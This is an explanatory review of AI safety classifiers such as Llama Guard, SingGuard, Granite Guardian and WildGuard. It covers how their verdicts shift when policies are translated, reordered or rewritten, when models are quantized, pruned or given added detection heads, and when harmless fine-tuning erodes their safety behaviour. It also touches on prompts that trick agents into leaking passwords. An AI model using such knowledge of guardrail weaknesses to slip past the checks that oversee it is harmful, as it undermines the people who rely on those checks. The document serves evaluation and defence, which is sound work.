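|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0 to 2 of 60 | 3 (1.7%) |
| GPT-5-nano, average of three runs | 6 to 13 of 60 | about 27 (15%) |
| Glider | 22 to 32 of 60 | 78 (43%) |

The researchers warn against treating FlowJudge as the most reliable of the three, although it seems to be. It gave nearly everything a high score, with averages between 4.16 and 4.96 out of 5, and usually scored answers higher than a Farsi-speaking researcher did. A guardrail that approves almost everything will be consistent across languages but not very useful in any of them.

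The other two guardrails moved in opposite directions. On the English answers from Mistral Small, Glider became stricter. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 2.46 under the English policy to 1.26 under the Farsi one, further from the researcher's average of 3.3. On the same 30 answers, GPT-5-nano became more lenient, failing 11 under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi one. The researcher would have failed none of them, so here the translated policy gave the better result. Someone who translates a policy therefore can't assume the guardrail will shift in a particular direction and adjust the threshold to compensate.

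Totals can understate these changes too. Of the 180 answers, GPT-5-nano marked 29 as failing under the English policy and 20 under the Farsi one. About 27 verdicts changed, but the totals differ by only nine because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

The written explanations accompanying the scores also had problems, more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi. In one case, Glider criticised an answer for misusing several terms that didn't appear in it. In another, a guardrail given the Farsi policy assumed that a user was Syrian, although the question didn't mention nationality.

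It is unclear how much of Glider's 43% comes from the translation, because some of the disagreement may be random. The researchers ran Glider and FlowJudge only once because of limits on time and memory, and they do not report how often either changes its score when it reads the same English policy twice. The study also covers only one pair of languages and one subject, and one person provided the human scores.

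The researchers suggest adding examples in each language to the policy and telling the guardrail that language should not affect the score, but haven't yet tested either idea. They have tried giving guardrails tools such as web search to check facts. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes a session in which 35 people compared guardrails with and without such tools. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time. The session didn't measure whether tools reduce the differences between languages.

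### Replacing the rules

A paraphrase or faithful translation of a policy shouldn't change any verdicts, but a new rule should. If a school adds a ban on promoting energy drinks, the classifier should start blocking messages that recommend them. If it also starts blocking messages about orange juice, or stops blocking messages about dangerous stunts, those changes are unintended. The classifier can also fail to make the intended change and keep allowing messages that recommend energy drinks.

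Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for both kinds of failure in *LPG*. They first took content that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, gave that verdict in 64% of cases, and a version that reasoned before answering gave it in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained specifically to apply user-written rules, gave it in only 36%. It seems to have relied partly on its own standard of harm, regardless of the policy.

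Li and his co-authors then shuffled the order of the rules, which should not affect the verdicts. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B kept almost exactly the same accuracy, about 77%, because its new mistakes and new correct answers balanced out, but its verdicts on individual items were only 89% consistent across the different orders. The researchers were introducing a competing guardrail, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in existing ones, but anyone can repeat these tests on their own classifier.

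They also removed the entire policy, and the models then labelled almost everything safe. A copy of such a classifier without its policy would therefore let most harmful content through, possibly without an error message.

### Training a classifier to follow changing rules

One explanation for these failures is that a classifier trained on a single list of rules learns which content usually counts as unsafe, so the rules it is given have little effect on its labels. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, tried to prevent this by training their classifier on the same content under different policies, relabelling it for each one. The classifier, also called SingGuard, comes from the Chinese company Ant Group and handles both images and text.

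A training item might explain how to throw a punch in boxing. Its label under the default rules is safe. If the active policy forbids instruction in combat sports, the label becomes unsafe. If the policy then adds an exception for supervised lessons, and the item describes one, the label goes back to safe. A model can't get all three labels right by memorising that boxing is acceptable.

Bai and colleagues created such examples in several ways:

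- They showed the model the full list of rules, part of it, or a single rule, and varied the wording, titles and order.
- They edited rules by widening or narrowing them, adding exceptions, or changing what evidence or intent a violation requires.
- They had a language model propose entirely new rules, and used other models to check that each rule made sense and applied to the content.

The researchers discarded or revised any example whose label didn't match its active policy. After this training, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to improve SingGuard's reasoning. SingGuard begins its output with "safe" or "unsafe", and the reasoning that followed tended to support this first guess. The researchers therefore excluded the first word from the reinforcement learning updates, so that the reasoning could more easily correct a wrong guess.

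They tested the result on 2,000 examples in four equal groups. The table gives the accuracy of SingGuard in its slower reasoning mode and of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model that works with images and text.

| Correct verdict under default rules → under active rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
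| Unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Average | 64.65% | 74.15% |

The training helped SingGuard enforce new prohibitions. In the "unsafe → unsafe" group, the default rule that covered the content was missing, but a new rule also forbade it, so the classifier still had to apply an unfamiliar rule. SingGuard did much better than the general model on this group and on content that only the new rule forbade. It did slightly worse than the general model at allowing content that the active policy no longer prohibited.

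Even after this training, SingGuard missed 43% of the content that the default rules allowed but a new rule prohibited, so a developer who adds a rule can't assume that the classifier will enforce it. The improvement over other models is also smaller than it appears in the table, since Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a larger general model that reasons before answering, averaged 70.85%. SingGuard's reasoning mode takes about 7.3 seconds per item, compared with 0.4 seconds for its fast mode, which averaged 71.95%.

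The test rules were additions to the default policy, but language models had generated them by much the same method as the training rules. Rules that a school or charity writes for itself may be harder to follow. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach with text, training on 167 policies from 19 sets of safety categories, including rules that several organisations had written for their own purposes.

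### Classifiers with fixed categories

A bad translation of the policy doesn't affect classifiers with fixed categories, but those categories may not fit a particular organisation's rules. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples based on rules from eight domains, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. The rules came from over 150 real policy documents, and language models wrote matching safe and unsafe examples.

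Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags, so it equals 100% minus the miss rate. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. The table shows F1 out of 100 for three of the guardrails, with the miss rate in brackets.

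| Guardrail | Cybersecurity | Finance | Education | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 83.5 (24%) | 58.5 (39%) | 33.5 (77%) | 39.0 (71%) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 51.3 (48%) | 1.9 (99%) | 18.2 (87%) | 25.3 (77%) |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 85.0 (10%) | 90.4 (14%) | 80.0 (16%) | 63.8 (45%) |

A classifier's score in one domain is a poor predictor of its score in another. Llama Guard 4 does well on cybersecurity but misses about three-quarters of the violations in education, which include academic dishonesty and breaches of student privacy. Google's ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, misses nearly all violations in finance. Hu found that it also missed half of the harmful items in ordinary safety tests, though it rarely flagged harmless content. IBM's Granite Guardian does much better on specialised rules but still misses 45% of the violations in code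 generation.

A school that copies ShieldGemma and wants to ban plagiarism therefore needs to retrain it, add a second check or switch to a model that reads policies. (Llama Guard's users can also swap its list of categories.)

These scores are better for comparing guardrails than for predicting how one will perform in practice. Kang and colleagues balanced safe and unsafe examples, whereas most real traffic is harmless. A higher share of harmless messages produces more false alarms for each harmful message, so precision and F1 fall even if the classifier hasn't changed. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

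### A test for a modified policy

The maintainer of a forked policy can learn most of what matters by running the classifier on the same examples with the old policy and the new one. The important step is to decide beforehand which verdicts should change.

1. Collect a fixed set of examples, including many that lie close to the boundaries of the rules. OpenAI's validation data would be a good start for a teen policy.
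2. Write down the correct verdict for each example under the old rules and again under the new ones, before running the classifier. For a paraphrase or translation, the two should be identical.
3. Run the old policy twice, to see how many verdicts change by chance.
4. Run the new policy with the same model, settings and threshold.
5. Compare the verdicts one by one, and count the intended and unintended changes separately.

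Suppose a youth club rewrites the policy its classifier reads and tests the new version on 500 invented examples. The correct verdict stays the same for 400 and changes for 100. For simplicity, assume the classifier judged all of those 100 correctly under the old policy.

| Correct verdict, old → new | Examples | Verdicts that changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block → block | 200 | 22 | 16 new misses, 6 old misses corrected |
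| Allow → allow | 200 | 6 | 3 new false alarms, 3 old ones corrected |
| Allow → block | 50 | 31 | 19 newly forbidden messages still get through |
| Block → allow | 50 | 42 | 8 newly permitted messages are still blocked |

The first two rows contain 28 unintended changes. If running the old policy twice changed only five verdicts among the same 400 examples, chance is unlikely to explain all 28. Nine of them are improvements, but the maintainer should still count them because they show that the edit affected content it wasn't meant to affect. The false-alarm rate among the "allow → allow" examples is the same as before, even though six verdicts changed.

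The most serious problem is in the first row, where the miss rate has risen by (16 − 6)/200, or 5 percentage points. Because both policies judged the same examples, the 95% confidence interval depends on the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. With *b* new misses, *c* corrected misses and *n* examples, it is approximately

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

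This gives 5 ± 4.5 points, or about 0.5 to 9.5. If the club had set a margin of 5 points beforehand, it couldn't claim that the protection had survived. It should read the 16 new misses to see whether they have something in common, such as a shortened definition. After repairing the policy, the club should also test it on fresh examples, because a policy adjusted to fit 500 known messages may do worse on others.

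Testing a translated policy takes a little more work. Translating the test messages can soften a threat or lose an insult, so a fluent speaker should check that each message still deserves the same verdict. Bai and colleagues rechecked their translated training data for this reason. It also helps to run both versions of the policy on messages in both languages, as Mozilla.ai did. If verdicts change when only the policy's language changes, the maintainer should check the translated rules or try another classifier. If they change only with the language of the messages, the classifier may be weak in that language, and rewriting the policy may not help much.

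## Llama Guard: new categories, smaller versions and added parts

Llama Guard is a family of safety classifiers that Meta began publishing in December 2023. Meta encouraged people to retrain the model and replace its list of harm categories, and later released a much smaller version. Other companies have compressed Llama Guard or added parts to it. Several of these companies ran the original and modified versions on the same test, so there is much more evidence about what survives modification than for the teen policies.

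### How a language model becomes a classifier

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built the first version of Llama Guard from Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. Llama Guard's input has four parts: an instruction to check either the user's messages or the chatbot's replies, a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and the required output format. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

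In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The user's message is labelled safe and the reply is labelled unsafe, with the code O3 for criminal planning.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as a risk score. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.35 and "safe" 0.65, it will normally print "safe", but a program with a risk threshold of 0.3 will flag the message. Developers can lose the ability to set this threshold when they reuse the model through someone else's code. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a wrapper for Llama Guard 3 that returns the verdict and the category codes but no score.

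Inan and colleagues trained the model to follow whichever categories appeared in its input. They trained it on three-quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled pairs of prompts and responses. In some training examples they deleted the category that the content violated and changed the label to "safe". In others they deleted categories that didn't apply. They also shuffled the numbering so that the model could not learn that O3 means crime.

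### Three ways to adapt the original version

Inan and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt change on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, which has its own categories. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Classifier | Score on OpenAI's dataset |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own six categories | 0.837 |
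| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories, descriptions and examples | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation service, for comparison | 0.856 |

The examples, two to four for each category, included harmless items close to the boundary. They improved Llama Guard's performance more than the new list of categories did, and with them it outperformed the service OpenAI had built around those categories.

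These figures are weaker evidence of flexibility than they seem. Llama Guard scored 0.837 even with the wrong list, presumably because the two lists overlap a lot, so a model that ignored the new categories would also have done well. Li, Zhao and Xiao gave other classifiers a harder test by deleting a rule and checking whether the verdict changed. The scores also combine results across all thresholds, so a developer can't use them to work out how many harmful messages will get through at the threshold in use.

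In the third adaptation, Inan and colleagues changed Llama Guard's weights by fine-tuning it on ToxicChat, where it had scored 0.626 beforehand. With 20% of the ToxicChat training data, it performed about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all of it. Llama Guard's earlier training on one set of harm categories had evidently made another set easier to learn, which is useful to a small organisation that can afford to label only a few thousand messages.

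However, they report the fine-tuned model's results only on ToxicChat. They don't say whether it could still recognise violations of its original six categories, and a developer who fine-tunes a classifier for a new purpose may still be relying on it for the old one. (Fine-tuning on general instructions that have nothing to do with moderation carries a risk of its own.)

### A version small enough for a phone

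Guard models usually need a graphics processor to respond quickly. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), current guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and take on the order of seconds to respond on an ordinary processor. The paper's solution is to train much smaller classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3, a process called distillation.

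Meta had already shrunk the model in a different way. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) reduced the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 from 2.8 to 0.4 gigabytes.

- They pruned the network, removing four of its 16 layers and narrowing part of each remaining layer from 8,192 units to 6,400.
- They stored the weights in 4 bits, so each weight is a whole number from −8 to 7. Each group of 256 weights shares a scaling factor that converts these back into approximate values.
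- They cut the output layer from about 128,000 possible tokens to 20, since a classifier only needs to write its verdicts and category codes.

Meta did the rounding during training instead of afterwards, so training could adjust the weights to compensate. People who compress the finished model with a standard tool usually skip that step. Downstream users can rewrite the category descriptions, but the model can't print a label that needs a token missing from its smaller output layer.

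In English, the compressed version did slightly better than the one-billion-parameter original. In French, its F1 score fell from 93.9 to 87.3 out of 100, which means about 29 errors for every 100 harmful items correctly flagged, up from about 13. In German, the false-alarm rate more than doubled. Fedorov and colleagues write that F1 was on par or higher in five of eight other languages, but their table supports this for only four.

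A German developer who read only the English result would therefore not know about the extra false alarms. The page for *Llama-Guard-3-1B-GGUF-INT8 (Optimized for Android)*, an unofficial 8-bit copy, cites German false alarms of about 14.5% in the 4-bit version as a reason to use 8 bits. The uploader also claims that the 8-bit copy keeps about 99% of the original's precision.

### Outside tests of quantized classifiers

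There is little independent evidence on quantized guard models. The most useful comes from Red Hat AI, part of the software company Red Hat, which made an 8-bit copy of the newer Llama Guard 4 and published scores for both versions. The copy's miss rate was higher than the original's on AART, a collection of harmful prompts (23.1% against 22.4%), and lower on AdvBench (6.5% against 6.9%). Both differences would be acceptable under a margin of 1 percentage point.

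These two datasets can't show whether false alarms increased, though. The published F1 scores exactly match what the formula gives for 100% precision, as expected when a dataset contains no harmless items. The German result suggests false alarms are worth checking too.

Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) report a less favourable result in *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications*. They ran 100 adversarial prompts through several models. Llama Guard 3-8B detected 33% of them, and its 8-bit version detected 28%. Shahin and Alsmadi concluded that quantization "appears to be a poor strategy for security deployments".

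Their data can't support this. If the 8-bit version missed ten prompts that the original caught and caught five that the original missed, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −2.5 to 12.5 points, which includes zero. They also asked "is this prompt safe or not?" instead of using the prompt format Llama Guard learned in training. They reported no results on harmless prompts, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored highest. An ordinary one-billion-parameter Llama model, with no training as a classifier, detected 73% of the unsafe prompts.

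Some people who compress Llama Guard choose between versions without checking its verdicts. The Hugging Face user eaddario publishes several compressed copies of Llama Guard 3-8B and selects them partly by their perplexity on Wikipedia passages, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eaddario also measures how far each copy's output probabilities differ from the original's. Neither check measures safety directly, and Kadadekar found that some compressed chat models kept their general quality while refusing far fewer harmful requests.

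Comparing individual verdicts would be more informative. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites earlier research on quantized chat models in which 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. It also cites a related study in which uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. If classifiers behave similarly, most changed verdicts will be on borderline messages, and an easy test includes few of those.

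Errors in a small classifier can also affect research on other models, because researchers use guard models to judge whether chatbots have become less safe. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) compared such judges on eight chat models before and after 4-bit quantization. Llama Guard 3-1B matched the study's corrected refusal detector on the direction of change for six of the eight models. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier that labels refusals separately from harm, matched it for all eight.

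### Llama Guard 4

Meta's next version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and handles images as well as text. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes it as a drop-in replacement for the 8-billion and 11-billion versions of Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 4 does not replace the small model, which Meta says still has value on devices such as phones. Developers who use the compressed version therefore have no direct successor, and Llama Guard 4 needs far more memory.

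Meta says Llama Guard 4 matches or exceeds the overall performance of its predecessors. The table shows Meta's in-house results, which Hugging Face also published, for checking chatbots' replies. The brackets show the change in percentage points from Llama Guard 3-8B for text and from the 11-billion-parameter version for images.

| Content | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 31% (−4) | 11% (−3) | 61 (+8) |
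| Multilingual text | 57% (+2) | 3% (−1) | 51 (0) |
| One image | 59% (−10) | 9% (0) | 38 (+8) |
| Several images | 39% (−20) | 9% (−1) | 52 (+17) |

Meta's summary is fair if "performance" means F1. But on multilingual text, F1 stayed the same because the model missed slightly more harmful replies and raised slightly fewer false alarms. A service for Spanish or Hindi speakers that upgraded because of the summary might have become a little less protective. The multilingual row is an average, so the loss in one language could be larger than 2 points. These scores are much lower than the compressed model's, but they come from different tests and aren't directly comparable.

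### Adding detectors without changing the weights

Llama Guard's categories mostly concern what a chatbot says. An AI agent that can read files and run programs raises other risks, such as a message that tricks it into sending passwords to a stranger. *SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a sister project of Ant Group's SingGuard, tried to add detectors for these risks to Llama Guard 3-8B. The researchers chose this model because it had by far the most downloads of any content classifier they compared, at 5.31 million.

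The system leaves Llama Guard's own weights unchanged and trains only seven added classification heads, tiny networks with 64 hidden units that each output the probability of one kind of risk. Each head takes as input Llama Guard's internal state at the last token of a message, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has read. A head has about 260,000 weights, compared with Llama Guard's 8 billion. Five heads check users' messages and two check agents' responses. The heads were trained on over a million examples generated by other language models. The system flags a text if any relevant head gives a score above 0.5.

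F1 rose by 17.6 points on the main test of users' messages. The table gives the results for all three tests, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published precision, recall and number of items in each test.

| Test | F1 | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' messages | 67.7 → 85.2 | 47.5% → 5.9% | 2.3% → 23% |
| Agents' responses | 83.6 → 92.4 | 22.9% → 6.0% | 6.7% → 8.5% |
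| Messages adapted from five public datasets | 82.3 → 85.3 | 13.0% → 2.7% | 51% → 64% |

The fall in missed attacks is impressive, but harmless messages also became ten times as likely to trigger an alarm on the main test. In a service with 99,000 harmless messages a day, false alarms would rise from about 2,300 to nearly 23,000. The real number would probably be lower, because Li, Yi and colleagues deliberately wrote harmless test messages that resemble attacks. An operator could also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for each head, but would then miss more attacks.

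The gain was smaller on the third test, where F1 rose by 3 points. The researchers adapted that test from other groups' datasets. They created the first two by much the same method as the training data, although they used different prompts and removed near-duplicates. They acknowledge that building the categories, the training data and two of the three tests themselves may have inflated their results. No independent team is known to have repeated the experiment.

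Unlike compression and fine-tuning, this method guarantees that Llama Guard's original verdicts stay the same, given the same input and settings. A developer who wants both kinds of protection has to keep running the original classifier, because the new heads detect different risks. If the system blocks a message whenever either part flags it, it can't miss anything the original caught, but it will raise at least as many false alarms.

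### Losses that an average can hide

Most of the groups that modified Llama Guard protected it in one of two ways. Meta and Red Hat tested the smaller versions against the originals, and Ant Group left the original weights unchanged. But retesting is only as reliable as the test, and a single average can hide a serious loss in one category, just as the English score hid the problem in German.

The first Llama Guard's overall score mostly reflects how well it recognises crime, because criminal planning accounted for 58% of the harmful responses in its dataset. With the threshold at 0.5, the model missed 13% of harmful responses overall. When Inan and colleagues tested one category at a time, it missed 12% of the responses about criminal planning but between 22% and 25% of those about violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, and self-harm. In normal use, the model would catch some of these,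 because it may flag a response as criminal even if it fails to recognise it as violent.

Self-harm made up only 1.3% of the harmful responses. If a modified version missed all of them instead of a quarter, its overall miss rate would rise by about 1 percentage point. It would still pass a test that allows a 2-point rise, even though it would offer no protection to users at risk of suicide.

F1 can also hide a change in the type of error. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reports that the model has the same F1 score as Llama Guard 2 on XSTest but a lower false-alarm rate. On the same test items, fewer false alarms would raise F1 unless the model also missed more harmful items, so, rounding aside, Llama Guard 3 must have missed more. Missing more harmful items in exchange for fewer false alarms may be acceptable for a shop but not for a children's app.

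Reporting every category separately would solve the problem only if each had enough examples. Inan and colleagues' test set had about 24 self-harm responses, and the model missed about six. If a modified version missed nine, chance could easily explain the difference. A 5-point margin requires roughly 280 harmful items when both versions miss 10%, by the calculation in the first section. Llama Guard 3 covers 14 categories in eight languages, so testing every combination to that standard would take more than 31,000 harmful items. A German school that wants to use a compressed copy could begin with a few hundred German messages about self-harm and sexual content, and a similar number of harmless ones on the same subjects.

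## Fine-tuning safety classifiers on harmless data

When Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard on ToxicChat examples labelled for moderation, it got better at moderating that kind of chat. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained three safety classifiers on harmless examples unrelated to moderation and concluded that this can destroy a classifier's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the three refused 85% of harmful prompts before the training and none afterwards.

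If this is right, a well-meaning developer could disable a guardrail without using any harmful data. But the evidence is much weaker than the headline figures suggest. The researchers mostly tested the classifiers as if they were chatbots, and the most dramatic result may come from a failed training run.

### The experiment

The three classifiers were IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, Meta's Llama Guard 3-8B and WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues trained each one on the same 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with suitable answers, for three passes through the data. They used a popular method that needs relatively little computing power because it stores the original weights in 4 bits, keeps them fixed, and trains only a small set of added weights. With 32 examples per update, each classifier received about 190 updates.

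The researchers then gave each classifier 20 harmful prompts and sorted the outputs by keyword. Outputs that explicitly declined counted as refusals, those that provided harmful content counted as compliance, and the rest counted as ambiguous. The last column below is for classifiers trained on the same data with the researchers' proposed repair.

| Classifier | Outputs | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with repair |
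|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Refusals | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| | Ambiguous | 15% | 100% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Refusals | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| | Ambiguous | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| WildGuard | Refusals | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| | Ambiguous | 65% | 90% | 80% |

Hossain and colleagues also tested WildGuard on a larger set of harmful prompts from four public collections, using Llama Guard 3 to judge whether each output was unsafe. The share of unsafe outputs, called the attack success rate, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning but was 3.6% with the repair. They don't give the number of prompts, but all the published percentages fit 36, 67 and 14 unsafe outputs from 392 prompts.

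### How the classifiers changed inside

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where similar prompts tend to lie close together. In a good safety classifier, harmful prompts should lie in one region and harmless prompts in another. This arrangement is the "safety geometry" in the paper's title.

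Hossain and colleagues recorded the points for 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts before and after fine-tuning. (There were only 58 different prompts, because they repeated some to fill the places.) They compared the two sets of points with several measures:

- The distance between classes is the distance from the average harmful point to the average harmless point.
- The Fisher score divides this distance by the combined spread of the two groups. If the averages are 10 units apart, the score is 1 when each group has a spread of 5, but only 0.25 when each has a spread of 20.
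- CKA, or centered kernel alignment, compares the overall pattern of similarities among the prompts. It is 1 if the pattern is unchanged, even if all the points have moved together, and 0 if nothing of the pattern remains.
- The drift ratio is the distance the points moved along directions that the researchers associate with safety, divided by the total distance they moved.

The table shows these measures at the last layer the researchers examined.

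| Measure | Granite Guardian | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between classes | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| CKA, compared with the original | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Drift ratio | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The researchers explain these results with a "specialization hypothesis". They suggest that a guard model, which has only one job, stores the difference between harmful and harmless in a few internal directions. This is efficient, but training that disturbs those directions can wipe out everything the model has learned about safety. A model that spreads the same information more widely would lose less. On this account, Granite Guardian was damaged most because its safety information was the most concentrated.

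However, Hossain and colleagues never measured how concentrated the information was in the original classifiers. They inferred it from the damage that the hypothesis is supposed to explain. A fairer test would be to count how many directions are needed to separate harmful from harmless prompts in each classifier before fine-tuning, and then check whether the classifiers that need the fewest are damaged the most. This would require more than three models.

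The drift ratio puts the three classifiers in the same order as their loss of refusals, but it is hard to interpret. The researchers used 32 "safety" directions per layer. Their method ensures that one follows the difference between the average harmful and harmless points. The other 31 mainly follow differences among prompts within each group, such as subject or length, so movement along them may have nothing to do with safety.

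Hossain and colleagues also argue that geometry predicts a classifier's behaviour, but their measures are inconsistent. Llama Guard and WildGuard have the same CKA, although refusals rose in one and fell in the other. WildGuard lost most of its refusals even though its Fisher score improved slightly. They attribute this to damage in a later stage, where the model turns what it has recognised into a decision.

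Research on chat models offers some support for that second explanation. *DataShield* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning left a model's ability to recognise harm intact but made it more compliant in general, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the problem to disruption of an output-side mechanism that produces refusals. If a damaged classifier still recognises harm internally, a developer could perhaps repair it by training a small added head, like the ones that *SingGuard-NSFA* attached to a frozen Llama Guard. If that information is gone, the developer has to return to the original weights.

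### The proposed repair

Hossain and colleagues call their repair Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization. During fine-tuning, it penalizes changes that move the points representing harmful and harmless prompts.

1. Before training, run the original classifier on the 80 prompts and find the 32 safety directions in each of the chosen layers.
2. During training, run both the original and the changing classifier on these prompts, and measure how far each point has moved along each direction.
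3. Multiply each movement by a weight that represents the direction's importance, square the results and add them up. This sum is the penalty.
4. Every 20 updates, compare the changes that would reduce the penalty with those that would improve performance on the new task. If they conflict, strengthen the penalty. If they agree, relax it.

Training then tries to minimise

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty,

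where the task loss measures errors on the new training data and λ is the strength of the penalty. For one prompt at one layer, the penalty is

(*w*₁*m*₁)² + (*w*₂*m*₂)² + … + (*w*₃₂*m*₃₂)²,

where *m* is the movement along a direction and *w* is its weight. The weights average 1.

Suppose there are only two directions, an important one with a weight of 1.5 and another with a weight of 0.5. Moving 3 along the important direction and 1 along the other gives a penalty of 4.5² + 0.5² = 20.5. Moving 1 along the important direction and 3 along the other gives 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. The classifier can still change to suit its new task, but changes along the important direction are penalized much more.

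With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts and its CKA was 0.98. WildGuard's attack success rate was 3.6%, lower than the original's 9.2%. With 392 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were chosen.

It is less clear whether the penalty works for the reasons given. In WildGuard, it hardly affected the movement it was designed to prevent: average movement along the safety directions was 17.21 without it and 17.17 with it. Hossain and colleagues attribute the low attack success rate to a clearer separation between classes, citing a distance that rose from 37.1 to 62.7. But their main table shows the distance falling from 11.03 in the original to 8.64 in the repaired version, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

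The two features that distinguish this method from a plain penalty also look doubtful. Fisher information usually measures how strongly a small change would affect a model's output. The method approximates it by the squared size of the numbers that the classifier produces along each direction as it trains, so a direction can receive a high weight just because its numbers are large. Heavy smoothing in the formula for λ also limits each adjustment to 2.5%. Training runs for about 190 updates, which allows nine adjustments, so λ can only move from 0.1 to somewhere between roughly 0.08 and 0.125. A fixed penalty would probably have worked about as well.

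The paper contains no results from the experiments its introduction promised on each component's contribution. It also doesn't show how well the repaired classifiers performed the task they were trained for. This matters because a penalty strong enough to prevent all learning would also preserve safety, but it would make the fine-tuning pointless.

The most useful missing comparison is with replay, mixing some of the old safety examples into the new training data. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies replay for chat models. The proposed repair already requires a set of harmful prompts and a copy of the original classifier, and a developer who has those could train on the prompts with their correct labels instead. Unless the penalty works better than this, developers have little reason to accept the extra complexity.

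### What a refusal measures in a classifier

Llama Guard 3 is meant to output "safe" or "unsafe". If it correctly labels a request for bomb-making instructions "unsafe", it neither refuses the request nor gives the instructions, so the keyword test would probably call its output ambiguous. This would explain why the unmodified Llama Guard was ambiguous on 90% of harmful prompts and refused only 5%. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard as a classifier in *AdaptiveGuard*, and it detected 72 of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts.

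Llama Guard refused more often after fine-tuning, although Hossain and colleagues describe all three classifiers as degraded. Alpaca's examples teach a model to answer people in sentences. A classifier that learns this may say "I can't help with that" more often while becoming worse at giving the right label. Refusals in this test could also fall without any change in the classifier's verdicts.

The attack success rate has a similar problem. It measures how often WildGuard wrote something harmful, but in normal use a program reads only WildGuard's verdict and no user sees its other output. A version that labelled every harmful prompt as harmless, and printed nothing else, would have an attack success rate of about 0%. The rise from 9.2% to 17.1% is probably real, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase of about 3 to 13 percentage points. The simplest explanation is that training on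 instructions made WildGuard more likely to follow them, including harmful ones. The experiment didn't measure whether WildGuard also missed more harmful prompts.

The refusal test is also small. Granite Guardian originally refused 17 of 20 prompts (85%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 97%. After fine-tuning it refused none, with an interval of 0% to 17%, so the fall is far too large to be chance. WildGuard's fall from seven refusals to one is borderline evidence of a real change, and Llama Guard's change from one to three could easily be chance.

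Hossain and colleagues compare Granite's 85-point fall with a fall of about 55 points that they say earlier work found in chat models, and conclude that guard models are more fragile. But only one of their three classifiers, Granite, fits this conclusion. WildGuard's refusals fell by 30 points, and Llama Guard's rose by 10.

The paper also does not state whether the 20 test prompts were separate from the prompts used in the repair. If the two sets overlapped, the repaired classifiers were tested partly on prompts whose representations the training was designed to preserve. The behavioural tests also contained no harmless prompts, so they can't show whether any version had started flagging everything.

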